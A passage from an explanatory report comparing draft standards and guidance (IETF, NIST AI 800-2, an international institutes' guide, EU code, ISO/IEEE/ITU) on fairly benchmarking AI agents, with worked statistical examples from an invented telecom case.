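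Operators may be reluctant to do this, because an attacker could learn from the files how a network is built. Cui and colleagues recommend restricting access to task definitions and logs. The files can also contain the solutions, so publishing them would let future models train on the answers. An independent laboratory could hold the files and run the agents for everyone, though the draft doesn't propose this. Cui and colleagues have put off defining the process for contributing tasks until a later version.

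### Stricter rules for comparing model services

A third set of drafts on the benchmarking group's list gives more detail on how to compare two systems. *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) covers how fast a service delivers a model's output and how many requests it can handle. The draft excludes output quality, so it can't show which agent diagnoses faults better.

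In Gaikwad's draft, the system under test can be the software that runs the model, the complete service with its login and safety filters, or a compound system that also includes search and tools. Testers must declare this boundary before they start. Adding a similar rule to Contreras's draft would settle whether the network is part of the system.

The August 2026 revision of the draft requires testers comparing systems to send identical requests in the same order and use the same boundary and load settings. If the hardware differs, they must adjust for it and explain how. Gaikwad also provides a checklist that includes using the same success criteria and testing both systems at the same time if they share computers. Testers should vary the requests and check the results against samples of real traffic, in case a vendor has tuned its system to the benchmark. A companion draft, *Performance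 Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems* (Gaikwad, 2026), applies the method to particular kinds of systems and limits how readers should interpret the results.

Contreras could adopt most of these rules with few changes. To support a claim that one system is better, Gaikwad asks for confidence intervals, a suitable statistical test and at least three independent runs. But three runs would often be too few for agents. A run for Gaikwad is a whole test that may include thousands of separately timed requests, while an agent test may have only 50 tasks, each scored pass or fail. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, three runs of each agent often favoured the worse one. An operator testing network agents should instead base the number of tasks and runs on the smallest lead that would change which agent it chooses.

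## What the NIST, ISO, IEEE, ITU and MLCommons documents ask for and omit

The IETF drafts apply to agents in one industry. The US standards agency NIST has drafted broader advice, AI 800-2, on testing language models and agents with automatically graded benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the advice is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In early December, the AI news on NIST's website listed no final version.

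The draft contains nine practices, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a submission from a small advocacy group. They fall into three stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Objectives and benchmarks | Define what to measure and why; select benchmarks that fit |
| Running the test | Design the protocol; write the code; run the test and track results; debug it |
| Analysis and reporting | Analyse the statistics; share details and data; make qualified claims |

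Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well for tasks that are subjective, keep changing or involve people. For example, diagnosing a recorded network fault with a known cause suits an automated benchmark, but explaining the fault clearly to an engineer is harder to test this way.

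### Principles and settings in AI 800-2

NIST bases test design on comparability between models, external validity and cost control. The comment from Princeton University lists a fourth principle, performance optimisation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do.

These principles can conflict. Suppose the third telecom operator tested agent X last year with a limit of 60 minutes per fault, but its engineers now want an answer within 30. If it tests agent Y with the old limit, it can compare the result with X's. The new limit would be closer to real use but would prevent that comparison. Testing both agents with the new limit would satisfy both principles, but it requires more testing.

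The draft advises starting by writing down what the results are for. This helps with such choices and with deciding whether to compare models or finished agents.

The Box Commons praises the draft for treating the scaffold as a setting that evaluators have to choose. The limits on tokens, time and money are also such settings, as are the stopping conditions for open-ended tasks. If an agent has to make a program as fast as possible, for example, the tester could stop it after two hours or after three attempts without an improvement. An agent that improves slowly but steadily might win under one rule and lose under the other.

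Smith reports that NIST also considers internet access an especially important choice, because an agent may find the answers online. Memory and processors deserve the same attention, since changing them moved scores by 6 points in Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

NIST treats the number of attempts per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Its statistical advice distinguishes random variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of tasks. NIST's AI 800-3 covers this subject in more depth. According to the Princeton comment, the draft also warns that the analysis may not account for differences in prompts or test environments.

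NIST suggests publishing results for each task as well as averages, which would let readers compare two agents task by task. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The last practice, making qualified claims, means limiting a claim to what the test can support. Suppose the public benchmark on which agent Y scored 78% and agent X 72% had 500 recorded faults. "Y is better at diagnosing network faults" is an unqualified claim. A qualified version would be:

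*In their vendors' scaffolds, with 30 minutes per fault, Y diagnosed 78% of 500 recorded faults and X diagnosed 72%. The 95% interval for Y's lead is about 2 to 10 points. One fault in ten was in radio equipment.*

An operator with mostly radio faults can see from the last sentence that Y's lead may not hold in its network.

### Objections to AI 800-2

The Princeton researchers who developed the twelve reliability metrics described earlier argue that the draft concentrates on what agents can do and gives too little attention to how reliably they do it. They want reliability to be a separate objective and a fifth design principle, with tests like those in their study.

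In its draft, NIST mentions repeated attempts, tests of different prompts and measurement of worst-case behaviour. NIST and the Princeton researchers disagree about whether evaluators may treat these as optional. The researchers are right that evaluators shouldn't when an agent will work unsupervised, because similar average success rates can hide large differences in consistency, as they did for Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

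Requiring several runs for every test would go too far, though, because new tasks are sometimes a better use of the budget than repeats.

According to the same comment, faulty answer keys especially distort measures of calibration, which compare an agent's stated confidence with its success rate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent is 95% confident and correct in 95% of its runs. If the grader rejects a quarter of the correct runs, the agent's measured success rate falls to 71%, and it looks overconfident by 24 points. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

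Eighteen civil-rights and civil-society groups raised a different objection in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They want tests of systems used in housing, lending, employment and similar fields to check for discrimination. Evaluators would look at whether a system answers identical requests differently for people in different protected groups, and whether its decisions harm one group more than another.

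An average can hide such differences. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of housing enquiries correctly. One achieves 80% for every group of customers, while the other achieves 90% for three quarters of the customers and 50% for the rest. An evaluator would need results for each group to tell the agents apart, just as the telecom operators needed results for each kind of fault.

NFHA tested whether several language models steered home buyers by race. People reading the raw data found invented content and faults in the prompt templates that its automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that a provider may retire the model used as the grader. A tester can then no longer grade new agents the same way as old ones, but it can regrade the old runs with the replacement model if it kept the logs.

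The groups ask NIST to "require" several of these checks, but NIST can't do so in voluntary guidance. The guidance would become binding only if a regulator or public buyer adopted it, or a contract included it.

The Box Commons criticises the lack of advice on when to retest. A vendor can change the model or the scaffold at any time, so a score describes the agent only as it was on the day of the test. The group also wants guidance for certification tests, which, unlike informal comparisons, need a pass mark set in advance and an independent evaluator.

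### The centre behind the draft

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote AI 800-2. The centre has since been renamed, as shown on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) explains that "super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

ABC News carried this Associated Press report on 8 November. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

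NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft from the centre, which is open for comment from 24 November until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they use AI, so the draft concerns experiments more like METR's with programmers than agent benchmarks.

### Equal grading and equal prompting

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. This guide for independent evaluators builds on AI 800-2 and makes a useful distinction between how evaluators grade answers and how they obtain them. The network is a group of government AI institutes with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

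The network advises evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly with one model gives little information about its abilities. In the earlier notation, j should stay fixed in every comparison, while c may vary when comparing each model in its best scaffold.

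Using the same grader is not always enough, because it may reject more of one agent's correct work than of another's. The network advises evaluators to check automatic grades against human grades on a representative sample.

It also suggests prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of automatic ones:

estimated success rate = average automatic grade on all runs + average of (human grade − automatic grade) on the checked runs

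Suppose a language model grades 1,000 runs and accepts 80% of them, and people check 100 of the runs at random. If the model accepted 81 of these 100 and people accept only 72, the correction is −9 points and the corrected estimate is 71%. If the model wrongly accepted 11 runs and wrongly rejected two, the standard error is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.5 points for an estimate from the 100 human grades alone. When comparing agents, the tester should calculate the correction separately for each one, since the automatic grader may favour one of them.

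Adjusting prompts risks tuning the model to the test. The network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the reported result.

These shares would make many comparisons very imprecise. They would leave only 100 to 150 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for the final test. With one run per task and scores near 80%, two agents' scores would have to differ by about 6 to 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, compared with 3.5 points on all 500 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, only 13 to 20 of the 66 tasks would remain, and the gap would have to exceed 20 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks matters more than the share. Tuning on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and testing on the other 400 would keep the necessary gap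 near 4 points.

The guide has no rule for how much tuning each model should get, so an evaluator could try 20 prompts with one model and two with another and still follow it. But the network asks evaluators to document every change and its effect, so a reader could see the unequal effort.

Evaluators are advised to compare results on the exploratory set with the developer's published score to detect a provider that serves a degraded copy of a model. This won't work with such small sets. With five tasks, a copy whose true success rate had fallen from 80% to 60% would still solve at least four of them about a third of the time. The check needs dozens of tasks or many repeated runs.

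The guide does not cover agent evaluations, although the network says that the guide's practices also apply to many of them. For advice on scaffolds, test environments and reliability, the guide refers readers to AI 800-2, an example protocol from METR, the Princeton reliability study and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It also does not cover the interpretation of results, the step in which an evaluator would decide whether one agent is better than another. UK AISI says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its further guidance.

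### Assessments made for one organisation

NIST has also drafted advice for organisations that want to build their own assessment. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the draft, AI 200-2, which covers agents and many other types of AI. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST released the draft in August and took comments until 6 October.

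The framework has four stages and starts from the organisation's own goals. The result is a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of "Events" and "Tools" with which the organisation tests its AI systems. These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST seeks comments on new AI evaluation framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute.)

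An operator could use the framework to choose between agents X and Y for its own network, because a test built around that network's faults, tools and rules is more informative than a public benchmark. But if operators A and B each build their own assessment and test different agents, their scores will again come from different tests. They could avoid this by including a shared test in both assessments, such as the same 100 recorded faults.

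### Validity in the EU code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has an appendix that, according to the international network's guide, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This is stronger than NIST's voluntary advice, but the chapter covers the risks of powerful models, not how to choose between commercial agents.

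The three requirements also don't guarantee comparable results from two companies. One company could test its agent with a two-hour limit and another with an eight-hour limit. Both tests could be reproducible, support sound conclusions about the agent tested and resemble some real use. A regulator who wanted to know which agent was more capable would still need results for both agents at the same limit, or over a range of limits.

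### Standards that buyers can't easily check

Schlenoff noted in a 2026 keynote on NIST's priorities that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. Several formal standards bodies have related work, but little of it is public.

ISO/IEC TR 42106:2026, a technical report from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, covers the benchmarking of quality characteristics of AI systems. A technical report gives information and sets no requirements, so an agent can't comply with it. ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series on testing AI, covers generative systems that answer text prompts with text, which is narrower than agents that act through tools. ISO sells its documents, and its free previews usually stop after the scope and definitions.

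IEEE P3777 and ITU-T F.ACAIA-B are project names. The engineers' association IEEE puts a P before the number of a standard still in development. ITU-T, the standards branch of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, uses letters as a working name until it approves a document and gives it a number. Drafts circulate mainly among members of the two organisations, so outsiders can't check what either document will require for scaffolds, limits or repeated runs. If a vendor cites one of them in support of a score, the buyer should still ask for the test settings.

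MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, distinguishes research benchmarks from product benchmarks. This distinction resembles the choice between comparing models in a common scaffold and comparing agents as sold. MLCommons also has a maturity ladder for agents, which is useful for setting a minimum standard. Two agents on the same step can still differ in price and success rate, so a buyer has to compare them directly.

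### How the documents compare

The table covers the documents with enough public detail for a comparison. "Advised" means the document recommends a practice, and "mentioned" means it raises the subject without giving a clear rule. The entries for AI 800-2 are based on NIST's announcement, the trade press and the public comments. "Unclear" marks points that can't be determined from these sources.

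| Document | Scaffold | Resource limits | Repetitions | Grader checks | Task mix | Statistical comparison | Transfer between settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Advised | Advised | Mentioned | Mentioned | Unclear | Unclear | Mentioned |
| International network's guide | Mentioned | Mentioned | Advised | Advised | Advised | Absent | Mentioned |
| Contreras's IETF draft | Required in part | Mentioned | Required | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |

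Contreras's draft would only be guidance, so "required" is less strict than it sounds. "In part" means that the draft has no rule on the scaffold's code.

The network recommends reporting margins of error and calculating how many tasks a test needs. "Absent" in its row means it gives no rule for deciding whether a gap between two agents is real. An evaluator could report correct margins of error for both agents and still choose a poor method for comparing them.

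NIST and the network recommend making a test resemble the intended use, and Contreras proposes a metric for performance across different networks. Neither the network's guide nor the IETF draft gives a method for estimating how an agent tested in one setting would perform in another. An operator that wants to reweight published results for its own mix of faults has to find a method elsewhere and justify the assumptions.

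### A minimum record of each run

Documents that only recommend good practice can't prevent unequal tests, so some researchers focus on what testers should disclose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a card that describes the scaffold, and Ganhotra proposes an audit trail for leaderboards. The international network asks evaluators to keep full logs and a record of the model version, provider, exact code version, and all prompt, inference and scoring settings.

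For agents, a useful record would combine these and add details of each run:

- the task, its version and the number of the attempt
- the versions of the model, scaffold, test environment and grader
- the limits on time, tokens, money and memory, and whether the agent knew them
- the time and tokens used
- the reason the run ended, such as completion, a limit, an error or a refusal
- the grader's verdict and the log

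Many published results lack even the basic entries, such as the scaffolds missing from most of R&D World's table.

The invented telecom case shows how much a record can add. Suppose each operator tested its agent once on each of 200 faults and published these details:

| | Agent X in network A | Agent Y in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per fault | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Successful runs | 164 (82%) | 141 (70.5%) |
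| Successes that took more than 30 minutes | 20 | None |
| Failures caused by the time limit | 10 | 15 |

With a limit of 30 minutes, X would have had 144 successes, or 72%, and led Y by 1.5 points instead of 11.5. With 60 minutes, Y could have solved up to 15 more faults and reached 78%, so X would have led by 4 to 11.5 points. These figures assume that neither agent knew its limit, since an agent that knew it had less time might have worked differently.

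The totals alone would not have shown any of this. But the record can only narrow the range of results Y might have had with a longer limit, because nobody knows how its 15 interrupted runs would have ended. It also doesn't account for the difference between the networks, so Y may still be the better agent if network B has more hard faults.

Complete records also don't stop a vendor from publishing only its best round. The network describes a remedy, preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and a draft report before they start working with the model. Readers can then check whether the published rounds match the plan.

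The Canadian AI Safety Institute, as summarised by UK AISI, argues for as much transparency as possible, except for dangerous material and tasks that future models might train on. Testers could keep those files private and still publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Matching fingerprints would show that two agents had the same tasks without revealing the tasks. Different fingerprints would show that the files differed, but not by how much.

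To test two agents under equal conditions, someone must run both in the same place or reproduce the settings exactly. According to NIST's AI news, one of its divisions is starting a programme that gives researchers a sequestered testbed for evaluations. A laboratory with such a testbed could hold the operators' fault files and run agents X and Y on them with the same time limit and grader, without giving either vendor the answers.
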